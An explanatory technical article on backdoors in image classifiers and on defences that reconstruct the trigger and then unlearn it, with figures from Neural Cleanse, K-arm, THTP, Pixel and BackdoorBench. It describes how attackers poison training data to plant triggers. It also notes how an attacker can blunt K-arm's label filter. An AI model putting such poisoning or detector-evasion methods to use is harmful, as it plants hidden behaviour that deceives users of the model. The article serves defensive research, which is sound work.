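# Removing backdoors by reconstructing the trigger and unlearning it

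## What is a backdoor, and why reconstruct its trigger before repairing the model?

A backdoor is behaviour trained into a machine-learning model that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model works as its users expect. Researchers have studied backdoors mostly in image classifiers, which give each picture one label from a fixed list. A backdoored classifier usually gives every picture containing the trigger the same label, whatever the picture shows. The attacker chooses this target label in advance.

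Backdoors are a practical worry because many users hire a training service or download a finished model instead of training their own. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) showed that whoever trains a model can hide a backdoor in its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. They built a detector for American road signs that classified a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it had a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note on it. The detector also misclassified a photograph of a real stop sign near their office with a Post-it stuck on it.

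### A traffic-sign model with a white square

In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues trained a classifier on GTSRB, a German benchmark of colour photographs showing 43 kinds of road sign. Their trigger was a white 4-by-4-pixel square in the bottom right corner of a 32-by-32 image, covering about 1.6% of its area.

They planted the backdoor by poisoning the training data. They chose a target label at random, pasted the white square onto some of the training images, changed those images' labels to the target label and trained the model on the poisoned and clean images together. The poisoned share ranged from 10% to 20% across their tasks. A model trained this way has to learn to give ordinary signs their correct labels and to give any sign with the square the target label. If f is the classifier, x a clean image with correct label y, B the operation that applies the trigger and t the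 target label, the attacker wants f(x) = y and f(B(x)) = t. In the all-to-all variant, the wrong label depends on the correct one. For example, class 3 becomes class 4 and class 4 becomes class 5.

Clean accuracy, the share of trigger-free test images that the model labels correctly, was 96.51%, against 96.83% for the same network trained on untouched data. The attack success rate (ASR), the share of images carrying the trigger that the model assigns the target label, was 97.40%. A customer who tried the model on her own pictures would see a loss of about a third of a percentage point and would have no reason to suspect anything.

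Papers differ a little in how they count ASR. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) leaves out test images that already belong to the target class, because a correct answer on those would count as a successful attack. If they were included, a perfect classifier with no backdoor would have an ASR of 10% on a test set with ten equally common classes. The difference hardly matters when an attack succeeds 97% of the time, but it matters more after a repair, when the ASR is in single figures.

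### How the attacks differ

The white square follows the method of Gu and colleagues, and the literature uses the name BadNets for any attack that puts a fixed patch in a fixed place and changes the labels. Trojan Attack also uses a visible patch or watermark, but the attacker computes the pattern rather than choosing it freely. According to Wang and colleagues, the attacker finds a trigger that drives chosen neurons inside the network to their strongest response, then retrains the model with that trigger, without needing the original training set.

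Other attackers spread the trigger over the whole picture. In the Blended attack, from *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) mixed a second image k into the original image x, so that B(x) = αk + (1 − α)x, keeping α small so that the mixture is hard to see. For k, they used either a Hello Kitty cartoon or random noise. BppAttack instead changes the picture's colours. According to *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), it rounds them to fewer levels (quantisation) and scatters the rounding error over nearby pixels (dithering).

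*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses a slight warp of the whole image as its trigger, instead of adding a pattern. A fixed map sets where each pixel takes its colour from. The map is the same for every image, but the resulting change in pixel values depends on the image. Nguyen and Tran found that their early models responded to small pixel artefacts of the warping, which made the backdoor easy to find. They therefore also trained on images warped by other, randomly altered maps, with their correct labels, so the finished model responds to one particular warp and not to similar ones.

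*Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, describes a trigger designed to vary from image to image. In this Input-Aware attack, a small generator network produces a separate pattern for each image. During training, the attacker also pastes patterns onto images they weren't made for and keeps the correct labels on those images. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the attack success rate (ASR) was 99.32% when each image carried its own pattern. When the patterns were swapped, the model still gave the correct label 88.16% of the time.

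A careful person checking a BadNets training set could spot the stop signs labelled as something else. The label-consistent attack avoids this by poisoning only images that truly belong to the target class. Pasting a trigger on such images achieves little by itself, because the model can already classify them from their ordinary content. Turner and colleagues therefore first made the images harder to recognise, either by blending them towards another class with a generative model or by turning them into adversarial examples (inputs changed slightly, by optimisation, so that a model gets them wrong). This made the trigger the easiest clue to the label.

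An attacker has to train a backdoor into the model, and in most of these attacks a single trigger then works on nearly any image. Adversarial examples differ in that they require no tampering with the model, and each alteration is normally tailored to one image.

### What the defender has and lacks

The defender usually has a trained model from a source she does not fully trust. Wang and colleagues assume that she can read and change its weights, has the computing power to run and retrain it, and has some correctly labelled images without triggers (the clean set). The clean set is typically small. In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) allow the defender 5% of the original training data, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10.

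The model's user does not know the trigger or the target label and has none of the poisoned images. She often does not know whether there is a backdoor. She could throw the model away, but Wang and colleagues point out that another supplier may be hard to find and that users frequently lack the data to train a replacement.

The defender also can't measure the ASR without the true trigger, so she has to judge a repair by other means. Every ASR figure in this literature comes from researchers who know the trigger because they planted the backdoor themselves.

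### Reconstruct, stamp, fine-tune

To repair the model, the defender first holds its weights fixed and searches for a pattern that, when applied to clean images, changes the model's answers the way a backdoor would. Papers call this search trigger inversion or reverse engineering, and the pattern it finds is the reconstructed trigger. She then stamps the pattern onto images from her clean set. In the last step, called unlearning, she fine-tunes the model (continues training it from its current weights) on a mix of clean and stamped images, all with their correct labels.

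The procedure is poisoning run backwards. The attacker trained on pairs (B(x), t). The defender writes B′ for her reconstruction of B, trains on pairs (B′(x), y), and keeps pairs (x, y) in the mixture so that clean accuracy does not suffer. In its simplest form she looks for weights that make the sum of two losses small over the clean set:

L(f(x), y) + L(f(B′(x)), y)

where L measures how far the model's output is from the correct label. If B′ equalled B, this would be ordinary supervised training on exactly the inputs that go wrong. In practice B′ is an estimate, sometimes a poor one, and the search that produces it can be expensive. That cost needs a justification, because the defender could also drop the second loss and fine-tune on clean images alone.

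### Why clean images may not be enough

The usual reason for reconstructing the trigger first is that clean images rarely activate the backdoor, so training on them gives little signal to change it. Gu and colleagues had found groups of neurons near the end of a road-sign detector that became active only when the trigger was in the picture. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) explains why training on clean images can leave such neurons unchanged. In the networks it studied, a neuron computes max(0, w·h + b), where h is the output of the previous layer and w and b are the neuron's own weights. If w·h + b is negative for every clean image, the neuron outputs zero, and a slight change in w affects neither the output nor the loss. Training adjusts each weight in proportion to its effect on the loss, so w doesn't change. The weights that carry the neuron's output onward don't change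 either, because they are multiplied by zero. The backdoor can therefore remain intact even after many passes through the clean images.

The argument is too strong in this strict form. Wang and colleagues measured the neurons most closely tied to the backdoor in six models. In the traffic-sign model, these neurons had an average activation of 304 on images with the white square and 43 on clean ones. Across all six models, the trigger raised activation by a factor of roughly four to twelve. The neurons were much less active on clean images but still active, so clean training should be able to affect them to some extent.

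The repair experiments in *Fine-Pruning* also gave mixed results. Fine-tuning on clean data cut the ASR of a face-recognition backdoor, triggered by a pair of sunglasses, from 100% to zero, which should not happen if fine-tuning could not change the backdoor's neurons. The ASR of a speech backdoor fell from 77% to 43.5%, and that of a road-sign backdoor fell only from 99.1% to 92.1% (the road-sign attacker wanted any wrong answer, so ASR there measures lost accuracy). Liu and colleagues also built an attack that forces the backdoor into neurons that clean images do use. If dormancy were the main obstacle, clean fine-tuning should work clearly better against this version. It did on road signs, where it left an ASR of 41.9%, but on speech it did slightly worse than before, leaving 52%.

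Zhu and colleagues later ran a broader comparison, on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the training data as the clean set. Their results for the attacks described above, all in per cent, were:

| Attack | ASR before | ASR after clean fine-tuning | Clean accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.79 | 1.70 | 91.82, 90.29 |
| WaNet | 98.90 | 1.26 | 92.80, 93.14 |
| Label-consistent | 99.93 | 10.76 | 84.55, 90.38 |
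| Trojan Attack | 99.99 | 35.50 | 93.47, 92.59 |
| Input-Aware | 98.35 | 65.85 | 94.03, 93.00 |
| Blended | 97.71 | 82.22 | 93.44, 92.48 |

The BadNets row is hard to reconcile with the dormancy argument, which came from observations of BadNets models. It also differs from the result for the white-square model, where one epoch (a single pass over the data) of clean fine-tuning left the ASR above 95%, while stamping with a reconstructed trigger brought it below 1%. Zhu and colleagues trained for much longer, 100 epochs in the run they examined closely, which may account for part of the gap. The networks also differed. Because the results are mixed, "clean fine-tuning does not work" is not a safe general statement, although *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a survey of repair methods, cites one group that tried it on several combinations of a model's weights and found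 it largely ineffective for all of them.

Zhu and colleagues explain the failures differently. A backdoored model already labels clean images correctly, so the loss on them is close to its minimum and training on them barely changes any weight, whether or not that weight serves the backdoor. In one late layer of a model with the Blended backdoor, they found that the gradients, which determine how much training changes each weight, were very small across all 512 neurons. They were no smaller for the neurons most involved in the backdoor than for the rest. This is evidence against dormancy as the cause in this model, though it comes from one attack and one batch of 256 images.

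They also used their explanation to develop a repair method that needs no trigger. At each step, they shift the weights in the direction that increases the loss, moving larger weights further, and compute the update from the shifted weights. Across ten attacks, including the six in the table, this left an average attack success rate (ASR) of 2.47% and an average clean accuracy of 92.10%. Reconstructing the trigger is therefore one of several ways to repair a model, and the extra work it takes needs to be justified.

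A well-made stamped image would help under either account. It activates the neurons that clean images leave inactive, and the model is badly wrong on it, so the loss is large and the weights receive a large update. This is still a hypothesis, but experiments can test it. If it is right, stamping should remove backdoors that survive clean fine-tuning, including Blended and Input-Aware, and a reconstructed trigger that fails to activate the backdoor should do little better than no trigger at all.

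## How is a candidate trigger reconstructed in pixel space?

A defender using Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest patch that makes the model give one particular label to images of every other class. This patch, B′, is her estimate of the attacker's trigger. If the label has a backdoor, the smallest patch can be no larger than the attacker's own trigger. For example, if a 16-pixel square is enough to make the model give any road sign the target label, the smallest patch covers at most 16 pixels. For a label without a backdoor, the patch has to override what the images show, which normally takes many more pixels, so a small patch suggests a backdoor. Wang and colleagues describe the trigger as a shortcut into the target class.

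### The search for one label

A candidate trigger has two parts. The pattern Δ gives a colour for every pixel of the image, and the mask m gives every pixel a number from 0 to 1. Stamping a clean image x with them produces, pixel by pixel,

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

A mask value of 1 replaces the pixel's original colour with the pattern, 0 leaves the pixel unchanged, and 0.3 mixes 30% of the pattern with 70% of the original. The attacker's white square needs only zeros and ones. Wang and colleagues allow fractions because they search by gradient descent, which lowers the loss by changing each value in small steps, and a value limited to 0 or 1 can't change that way.

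The defender picks a candidate label t and looks for the m and Δ that minimise

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ‖m‖₁

over her clean images. Here ℓ is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to t. It is close to zero when the model confidently labels the stamped image t. The L1 norm of the mask, ‖m‖₁, is the sum of its values, so a solid 4-by-4 square has a norm of 16. All the images share one mask and one pattern, which stops the search from fitting a separate alteration to each picture.

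The weight λ balances the two terms. If it is too high, the mask shrinks until the images go back to their correct labels. If it is too low, the search can return a patch much larger than necessary. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the trigger still gives over 99% of the clean images label t. They found that detection was not sensitive to the exact percentage. In their main experiments they searched on the training set, which a real defender seldom has. When they used half of the test images instead, they could still tell every backdoored model from its clean counterpart, although for road signs half of the test set is over 6,000 images.

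### Which label is the target?

Any label could be the target, so the defender runs the search once for each label. Each search will normally find a patch that produces its label, even in a model with no backdoor, because a large enough patch can make the model give a picture any label. The defender therefore compares the sizes of the masks. A label with a much smaller mask than the rest is probably the target.

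Wang and colleagues use the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the mask sizes from their own median, to decide whether a mask is small enough to flag its label. They divide the distance of each mask's size from the median by 1.4826 times the MAD and call the result the anomaly index. The constant makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations if the sizes follow a normal distribution. They flag any label whose index is above 2 and whose mask is smaller than the median.

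In an invented example, a model has ten labels, and the searches return masks with norms of 16, 80, 85, 90, 92, 95, 98, 100, 105 and 110. The median is 93.5. The distances from it, in the same order, are 77.5, 13.5, 8.5, 3.5, 1.5, 1.5, 4.5, 6.5, 11.5 and 16.5, and their median is 7.5. The label with norm 16 scores 77.5 / (1.4826 × 7.5), or about 7. The next most extreme label, at 110, scores 1.5. An ordinary mean and standard deviation would make the small mask look much less unusual, at 2.8 standard deviations from the mean, because its norm pulls the mean down and inflates the standard deviation.

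Wang and colleagues tried the test on six backdoored models. Four had square BadNets triggers and recognised handwritten digits (MNIST), road signs (GTSRB) or faces (YouTube Face and PubFig). The other two were face-recognition models released by the inventors of Trojan Attack. All six scored above 3, and the clean versions scored below 2. The test also wrongly flagged 23 of the 1,283 labels in YouTube Face and one label in a Trojan Attack model.

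### How close the result comes to the true trigger

Wang and colleagues compared the reconstructed masks with the true ones:

| Model | Norm of true mask | Norm of reconstructed mask | Reconstructed as share of true |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 12.00 | 75% |
| GTSRB | 16 | 14.71 | 92% |
| YouTube Face | 25 | 22.79 | 91% |
| PubFig | 576 | 171.11 | 30% |
| Trojan Square | 3,481 | 311.24 | 9% |
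| Trojan Watermark | 3,598 | 574.24 | 16% |

The reconstructed triggers worked at least as well as the true ones, with success rates above 97.5%. In the four BadNets models, they appeared in the same place as the originals and looked roughly like them, though some pixels were missing and, in the colour models, many pixels were not white.

Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. First, a model may not learn the exact shape and colour of the trigger, so the pattern that activates the backdoor most effectively may differ slightly from the one the attacker used. Second, the λ term penalises every pixel, so the search drops those that aren't needed to activate the backdoor. We cannot tell from the norms alone how much each reason contributes.

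In the two Trojan Attack models, the reconstructed trigger was in a different place, looked different and activated mostly different neurons. Wang and colleagues put this down to the attack itself. Tying the trigger to a few chosen neurons has side effects on others, so a wider range of patterns activates the backdoor, and the search returns the smallest it can find. (They describe both triggers as at least ten times smaller than the originals, but the watermark's mask is only about six times smaller.)

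Any pattern that activates a backdoor is enough to detect it. Removing the backdoor may require a more accurate reconstruction of the trigger, because training a model to ignore a small patch in one place doesn't necessarily make it ignore a large square in another.

### Cost and limits

On the YouTube Face model, searching for one label's trigger took 14.6 seconds on average on an Nvidia Titan X graphics card, so all 1,283 labels took 5.2 hours. The Trojan Attack models, with 2,622 labels, could take up to 17 days. Wang and colleagues noticed that the ranking of labels by mask size stabilized early, so they stopped every search after about ten iterations. They then finished the search only for the 100 labels with the smallest masks and another 100 chosen at random to estimate the normal spread of mask sizes. This cut the time for YouTube Face to 1.3 hours and left the anomaly index almost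 unchanged.

The outlier test fails when the true trigger is large. On road signs, when the trigger was a white square more than 14 pixels wide (about a fifth of the picture's area), the reconstructed mask was as large as those of the clean labels. The limit was 18% of the picture for MNIST and 39% for YouTube Face, where it takes a larger patch to turn images into a clean label. Wang and colleagues point out that people can see a large trigger more easily, which is true of a white square but not of a faint trigger like Blended.

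The test also assumes that most labels are clean. Suppose the attacker plants separate backdoors for five of the ten labels in the invented model, so that the norms become 16, 18, 20, 22, 24, 95, 98, 100, 105 and 110. The median falls to 59.5, the MAD rises to 40, and the smallest mask has an anomaly index of only 0.7. In the GTSRB model the test became unreliable at a lower proportion, once more than 8 of the 43 labels had backdoors. The searches still produced a smaller mask for every infected label than for any clean one, so a person could have spotted the infected labels from the list of mask sizes.

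### K-arm: choosing which search to continue

Stopping most searches early risks discarding the target label, because its mask may not yet be among the smallest. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, describe a model with 14 labels whose target label still had one of the larger masks after ten steps, so it missed a shortlist of five.

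The number of searches also grows quickly if the backdoor affects only one class, for example by making the model classify stop signs, but no other signs, as speed limits, because the defender has to try every pair of victim class and target label. Together with the searches for a universal trigger, a model with N labels needs N + N(N − 1) = N² searches, or 529 for 23 labels. Neural Cleanse could not finish searching a model with 23 labels in 15 hours.

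The K-arm method borrows from the problem of a gambler who must keep deciding which of K slot machines to play. Each search is one machine, or arm. Every arm first gets two rounds, where a round is an attempt to find a smaller mask that still works on over 99% of the images. After that, K-arm gives one round at a time to the arm with the highest score

A = (‖M₁‖ − ‖M‖)/T + β/‖M‖

where M₁ is the arm's first working mask, M its current mask, T the time already spent on it, and β is 100,000. (Shen and colleagues print the subtraction the other way round, but their explanation requires this sign.) The fraction with T measures how fast the mask has been shrinking and matters most early on, when masks are large. The β term favours small masks, adding 50 to the score at a norm of 2,000 and 500 at a norm of 200. In 30% of rounds the program ignores the scores and picks an arm at random, so a target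 label that starts badly still gets another chance.

Shen and colleagues also filter the labels before searching. Poisoned training images still show their ordinary content but carry the target label, so a backdoored model tends to score that label fairly high even on clean images. For universal backdoors, they keep only labels that rank in the top quarter on at least 65% of clean images. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, this cut the number of labels from 1,000 to 20. An attacker can counter the filter by training the model to suppress the target label's score. At one setting, this lowered K-arm's detection accuracy to 70%, but also the model's accuracy from 80.0% to 71.4%.

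When two classes are similar, a search can easily return a natural feature instead of a planted trigger. For example, pasting a dog's nose on a cat may make a clean model classify the image as a dog. Between similar classes, a small patch should work in either direction, whereas a planted trigger usually works in only one. Shen and colleagues therefore also search in the reverse direction and favour class pairs where the two results differ.

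K-arm was tested on models from TrojAI, a competition run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA to tell backdoored models from clean ones. Over three rounds of the competition, plain K-arm classified 79% of models correctly and took 1,773 seconds per model. The filter cut the time to 138 seconds with almost no loss of accuracy. The check on similar classes raised accuracy to 89% and took 278 seconds per model. Neural Cleanse needed more than 30,000 seconds per model. Even at the end of K-arm's search, the target label had the smallest mask in only about 90% of backdoored models.

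K-arm keeps the stamping formula and essentially the same loss. It helps the defender find the target label in the time available, but there is little reason to expect the reconstructed trigger to look more like the attacker's.

### THTP: preferring a mask in one piece

The λ term keeps the mask small but does not keep its pixels together, because sixteen scattered pixels have the same norm as a 4-by-4 square. *Trigger Hunting with a Topological Prior for Trojan Detection* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) adds a loss that favours a mask with a single connected region. The method is known as THTP in the literature and as TopoTrigger in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026).

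The loss treats the mask as a flooded landscape whose height at each pixel is the mask value. As the water slowly falls, peaks emerge as islands, and two islands join when the water drops to the highest pass between them. An island's persistence is the height at which it emerges minus the height at which it joins a taller one. The loss is the sum of the squared persistences of all islands except the most persistent one. If the mask has one peak at 0.9, another at 0.6 and a pass at 0.2 between them, the loss is (0.6 − 0.2)² = 0.16. Gradient descent lowers the loss by pushing the smaller peak down and the pass up, until the smaller island disappears or joins the main one. The remaining patch can have any shape and sit anywhere in the image.

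Hu and colleagues also avoid running a search for every label. They search for a trigger that minimises the probability of the correct label, and let the model assign the image to any other label. Since that label may not be the attacker's target, they run the search three times, with an added loss that makes each new candidate differ from the earlier ones. With many labels, all three could still miss the target.

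Hu and colleagues search on each image separately, which matters more for repair. The loss doesn't require a candidate to work on other images, so some candidates may be ordinary adversarial examples. To separate these from real triggers, they train another network on a collection of models known to be clean or backdoored. A defender with one suspect model may not have such a collection.

In the fourth TrojAI round, THTP detected backdoored models with an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.58 for Neural Cleanse. AUC is the probability that a random backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. Part of the gap may come from the extra trained network. Using one candidate instead of three lowered THTP's AUC to 0.85. Removing the topological loss lowered it to 0.89, but results varied by about 0.05 between test splits, so this is weak evidence that the loss improves detection.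 The loss more clearly improved speed, reducing the search from about 50 iterations to 30.

### Pixel: searching without a mask

Tao, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, trace many of Neural Cleanse's poor results to the product of the mask and the pattern, m·Δ. Where the mask is close to zero, changing the pattern's colour barely changes the image, so the search gets almost no information about which colour to use. It gets similarly little information about the mask where the pattern's colour is close to that of the original image. The search can therefore settle on a poor combination of mask and pattern.

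The L1 norm adds to the problem because it counts a hundred pixels at 0.1 the same as ten pixels at 1. In a clean CIFAR-10 model, the patch that Neural Cleanse found for turning planes into dogs changed 725 of the 1,024 pixels, most of them only slightly, and worked on 66% of images. When Tao and colleagues removed the faintest changes, the patch's success rate began to drop quickly at around 150 pixels. Their method, known as Pixel, found a patch of 39 pixels that worked on 83%.

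Pixel has no mask. It gives each colour value in the image two numbers, b⁺ for raising it and b⁻ for lowering it, and computes

x′ = clip(x + 255·s(b⁺) − 255·s(b⁻)), with s(b) = ½(tanh(b) + 1)

The function s rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends, so the search can settle on no change or on the maximum change. A single variable running from full darkening to full brightening would work badly, because "no change" would lie on the steepest part of the curve, where the search is unlikely to stop. Clipping keeps the result within the valid colour range. The penalty replaces the mask's norm with the sum over all pixels of a more gently sloping version of s, using the largest value among the three colour channels at each pixel.

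Most of the comparison uses models with no planted backdoor, in which a patch can still exploit quirks of ordinary training. On eight pairs of ImageNet classes, Neural Cleanse altered about half of each image's pixels and changed the classification of 42% of unseen images on average. Pixel altered between 432 and 822 of about 50,000 pixels, changed the classification of 62% of unseen images, and took about half as long.

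Pixel's results on planted backdoors are less dramatic. In two TrojAI examples, it shrank the reconstructed patch from 381 to 86 pixels and from 616 to 351. Using it in K-arm improved detection accuracy by 2%, from about 90%. Pixel also detected WaNet models that Neural Cleanse missed, even though their trigger is a warp and not a patch.

A smaller patch makes the target label stand out more, which helps detection, but it is not necessarily closer to the attacker's trigger. Neural Cleanse's masks were already smaller than the true masks in all six models in the table.

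Tao and colleagues used a clean house-number classifier to test whether the patches are useful for training. After they trained it on images stamped with Pixel's patches, Neural Cleanse needed masks 121% larger on average to turn one class into another. Training with Neural Cleanse's own patches increased mask size by only 39% and gave slightly lower clean accuracy (93.45%, against 94.18% with Pixel's). The better search made training more effective in this experiment, though the model had no planted backdoor to remove.

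## How is the reconstructed trigger unlearned, and what did the first experiments show?

Once the search has produced a mask m and a pattern Δ, the defender holds both fixed and starts changing the model's weights. She leaves some of her clean images as they are (the set C) and stamps the rest (the set S). Every image keeps its correct label y. She then looks for the weights that minimise the average loss over all n images:

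(1/n) · [ Σ over C of ℓ(y, f(x)) + Σ over S of ℓ(y, f(x′)) ]

As before, ℓ is the cross-entropy and x′ is the image x stamped with m and Δ. Unlearning keeps the trigger fixed and adjusts the weights so that the model predicts y for x′, whereas the search adjusted the trigger to get the target label t from fixed weights. If she stamps a fifth of her images, the clean loss gets 80% of the weight in the average and the stamped loss gets 20%.

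### What one training step changes

The model computes a score for each label and converts the scores into probabilities. The slope of the cross-entropy with respect to a label's score is that label's probability, minus 1 if the label is correct. If a backdoored model gives a stamped stop sign a 98% probability of being a speed limit sign (the target) and a 1% probability of being a stop sign, the slopes are +0.98 for the target label and −0.99 for the correct one. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so it lowers the target's score and raises the correct label's score. If the model is 99% sure of the same sign without the stamp, the slope for the correct label is only −0.01. The slope for the stamped image is about a hundred times as large, which is more than enough to outweigh four clean images.

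The final layer computes a label's score by multiplying the output aⱼ of each neuron j in the layer before it by a weight and adding up the results. One step of size η on a stamped image x′ lowers the weight between neuron j and the target label by η·pₜ·aⱼ(x′), where pₜ is the probability of the target label. For any other image u, this change lowers the target's score by

η · pₜ · Σⱼ aⱼ(x′)·aⱼ(u)

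In this layer, the repair lowers the target's score on images with the true trigger to the extent that the true and reconstructed triggers activate the same neurons. In the traffic-sign model of Wang and colleagues, the neurons most closely tied to the backdoor had an average activation of 270 with the reconstructed trigger, 304 with the true white square and 43 on clean images. Counting only those neurons, one step lowers the target's score about seven times as much for an image with the white square as for a clean one.

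Clean images that belong to the target class also lose a little of their score, and the clean part of the loss corrects this. Once the model labels the stamped images correctly, pₜ is close to zero and the push weakens. Training also changes the earlier layers, but the effect of those changes on other images has no such simple formula.

### The Neural Cleanse recipe

Wang and colleagues take a 10% sample of the original training data, stamp the reconstructed trigger on 20% of it, leave all the labels unchanged and fine-tune the model for one epoch. For GTSRB, the 35,288 training images give a sample of about 3,529. About 706 of these are stamped, or roughly 16 for each kind of sign. If they kept the batch size of 32 from the original training, fine-tuning took about 110 weight updates. They estimate that the method takes one to two orders of magnitude less computation than training a new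 model.

PubFig has only 5,850 training images, so Wang and colleagues used all of them. The training set for the Trojan Attack models has 2.6 million photographs of faces, and a tenth of that is about 262,000, far more than someone who downloads a model is likely to have. They report that the amount of data and the share of images stamped with the trigger generally make little difference, but they give no figures.

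They also ran two controls. In the first, they stamped the images with the attacker's true trigger, which shows what a perfect reconstruction would achieve. In the second, they fine-tuned on clean images only. The table gives the ASR in per cent, measured with the true trigger in every column:

| Model | Before repair | Reconstructed trigger | True trigger | Clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
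| MNIST | 99.90 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 93.37 |
| GTSRB | 97.40 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 95.69 |
| YouTube Face | 97.20 | 6.70 | 0.00 | 95.10 |
| PubFig | 97.03 | 6.09 | 1.41 | 93.30 |
| Trojan Square | 99.90 | 3.70 | 0.00 | 10.91 |
| Trojan Watermark | 97.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

### How much the reconstructed trigger contributed

Unlearning with the reconstructed trigger cut the attack success rate (ASR) from at least 97% to at most 6.7% in all six models. The true trigger did better in four of them, tied in one and did worse by 0.05 percentage points on GTSRB. Wang and colleagues conclude that the reconstructed trigger is a good approximation. That is fair for most of the models, but on YouTube Face, an ASR of 6.7% would mean that about 4,300 of the 64,150 test images still received the target label, compared with none after unlearning with the true trigger.

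The overlap in neurons may explain the difference. For each model, Wang and colleagues identified the 1% of neurons that mattered most to each trigger, then divided the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one. The overlap was 0.89 for GTSRB, 0.81 for MNIST, 0.78 for PubFig and 0.58 for YouTube Face. The ASR left after repair rises as the overlap falls, from 0.14% for GTSRB to 6.70% for YouTube Face, which is consistent with the formula for the final layer. But four models are too few to establish the relationship.

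In these four models, all with BadNets triggers, training on clean images alone left the ASR above 93%, so the stamped images were clearly needed to lower it. In the two Trojan Attack models, clean images alone cut the ASR to 10.91% and to zero, leaving little or nothing for stamping to remove. The reconstructed triggers in these two models also matched the true ones least, with neuron overlaps of only 0.10 and 0.12. Their repair doesn't show that a poor reconstruction is good enough, because it hardly needed a trigger.

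Wang and colleagues suggest that Trojan Attack is easy to undo because it relies on a few specific neurons, whereas BadNets training spreads the backdoor over every layer. Another possible reason is that the Trojan Attack models still made many mistakes on clean images, which would have produced large losses and therefore large changes to the weights. Their clean accuracy was only about 71%, against 77.2% for the original model without a backdoor.

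A later experiment gives this second explanation some support. In *BackdoorBench*, a large benchmark of attacks and defences, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two models with label-consistent backdoors on clean images. The model with 5% of its training data poisoned already labelled 99% of those images correctly, and fine-tuning changed its neurons' activations only slightly. The model with 10% poisoned initially labelled 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed its activations much more and weakened the backdoor considerably. But this second model is unusual because the label-consistent attack poisons only images of the target class, which makes up a tenth of CIFAR-10, so at 10% no clean image of that class is left in the training set. Fine-tuning then trains the model on clean images of the target class for the first time, which may weaken the backdoor more directly.

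The GTSRB result is harder to explain this way. Clean fine-tuning changed the model enough to lower its clean accuracy by 4.5 points, but the ASR fell by only 1.7 points. Large changes to the weights don't remove a backdoor unless they affect the weights it depends on.

### What happened to clean accuracy

The same four columns for clean accuracy, in per cent, are:

| Model | Before repair | Reconstructed trigger | True trigger | Clean images only |
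|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.54 | 97.69 | 97.77 | 97.38 |
| GTSRB | 96.51 | 92.91 | 90.06 | 92.02 |
| YouTube Face | 97.50 | 97.90 | 97.90 | 97.80 |
| PubFig | 95.69 | 97.38 | 97.38 | 97.69 |
| Trojan Square | 70.80 | 79.20 | 79.60 | 79.50 |
| Trojan Watermark | 71.40 | 78.80 | 79.60 | 79.50 |

Unlearning with the reconstructed trigger reduced clean accuracy most on GTSRB, to 92.91%. Training on clean images alone reduced it further, to 92.02%, so stamping the trigger on images does not explain the loss. The cause is more likely something the runs shared, such as the small sample or the size of the training steps, but Wang and colleagues did not investigate it.

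The accuracy gains on the Trojan Attack models don't come from stamping either, because clean images alone raised accuracy by as much, to slightly above the original model's level. Most of the other differences between the last three columns are too small to interpret, especially since the table gives only one figure for each case. PubFig has 650 test images, so the gap between 97.38% and 97.69% there is two images.

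### What the six models leave open

All six models have a fixed patch or watermark as their trigger, which is the kind of pattern Neural Cleanse searches for. Wang and colleagues made the patch harder to reconstruct by replacing the white square with one made of randomly coloured pixels. They planted it in the four BadNets models, and unlearning still brought the ASR below 4.2%, while clean accuracy fell by at most 3.1%. The method also worked on triangles and checkerboards on road signs. But these triggers are still patches, and the experiments do not show whether the method works on a warp or a faint pattern over the whole image.

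The models were also small by later standards, with four layers in the MNIST network and 16 in the largest. Conditions favoured the defender, since both the search and the repair used the original training images.

The control with clean images lasted only one epoch. The 100-epoch runs by Zhu and colleagues, which did remove a BadNets backdoor, used about 70 times as many image presentations as the GTSRB repair. The control therefore shows that stamping removes these backdoors much faster than clean images do, but not that clean images would fail with longer training.

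A low ASR means that few triggered images still receive the target label, but the rest could be getting some other wrong label. In 2022, the first version of *BackdoorBench*, by Wu, Chen and colleagues, added a measure called robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that receive their correct label. If the ASR is 5% and robust accuracy is 60%, the model still gives 35% of triggered images a wrong label other than the target. Wang and colleagues did not report robust accuracy.

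### How Neural Cleanse did in later tests

The 2022 benchmark covered eight attacks and nine defences, with four datasets, five networks and poisoned shares from 0.1% to 10%. For Neural Cleanse, Wu and colleagues used 5% of the training data as the clean set and stamped a fifth of it. Their general setting for defences on CIFAR-10 was 100 epochs, against one in the original recipe. (They twice describe the repair step as pruning, but their settings include a stamped share, and the 2024 version groups Neural Cleanse with the fine-tuning methods, so the repair was probably unlearning.)

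Wu, Chen and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material of “BackdoorBench”*, found that the main weakness of Neural Cleanse was in detection. They repeated their runs with five random seeds, which change the initial weights and other random choices, and the attack success rate (ASR) after Neural Cleanse varied widely. The ASR fell sharply when the search detected that the model was backdoored and stayed high when it didn't.

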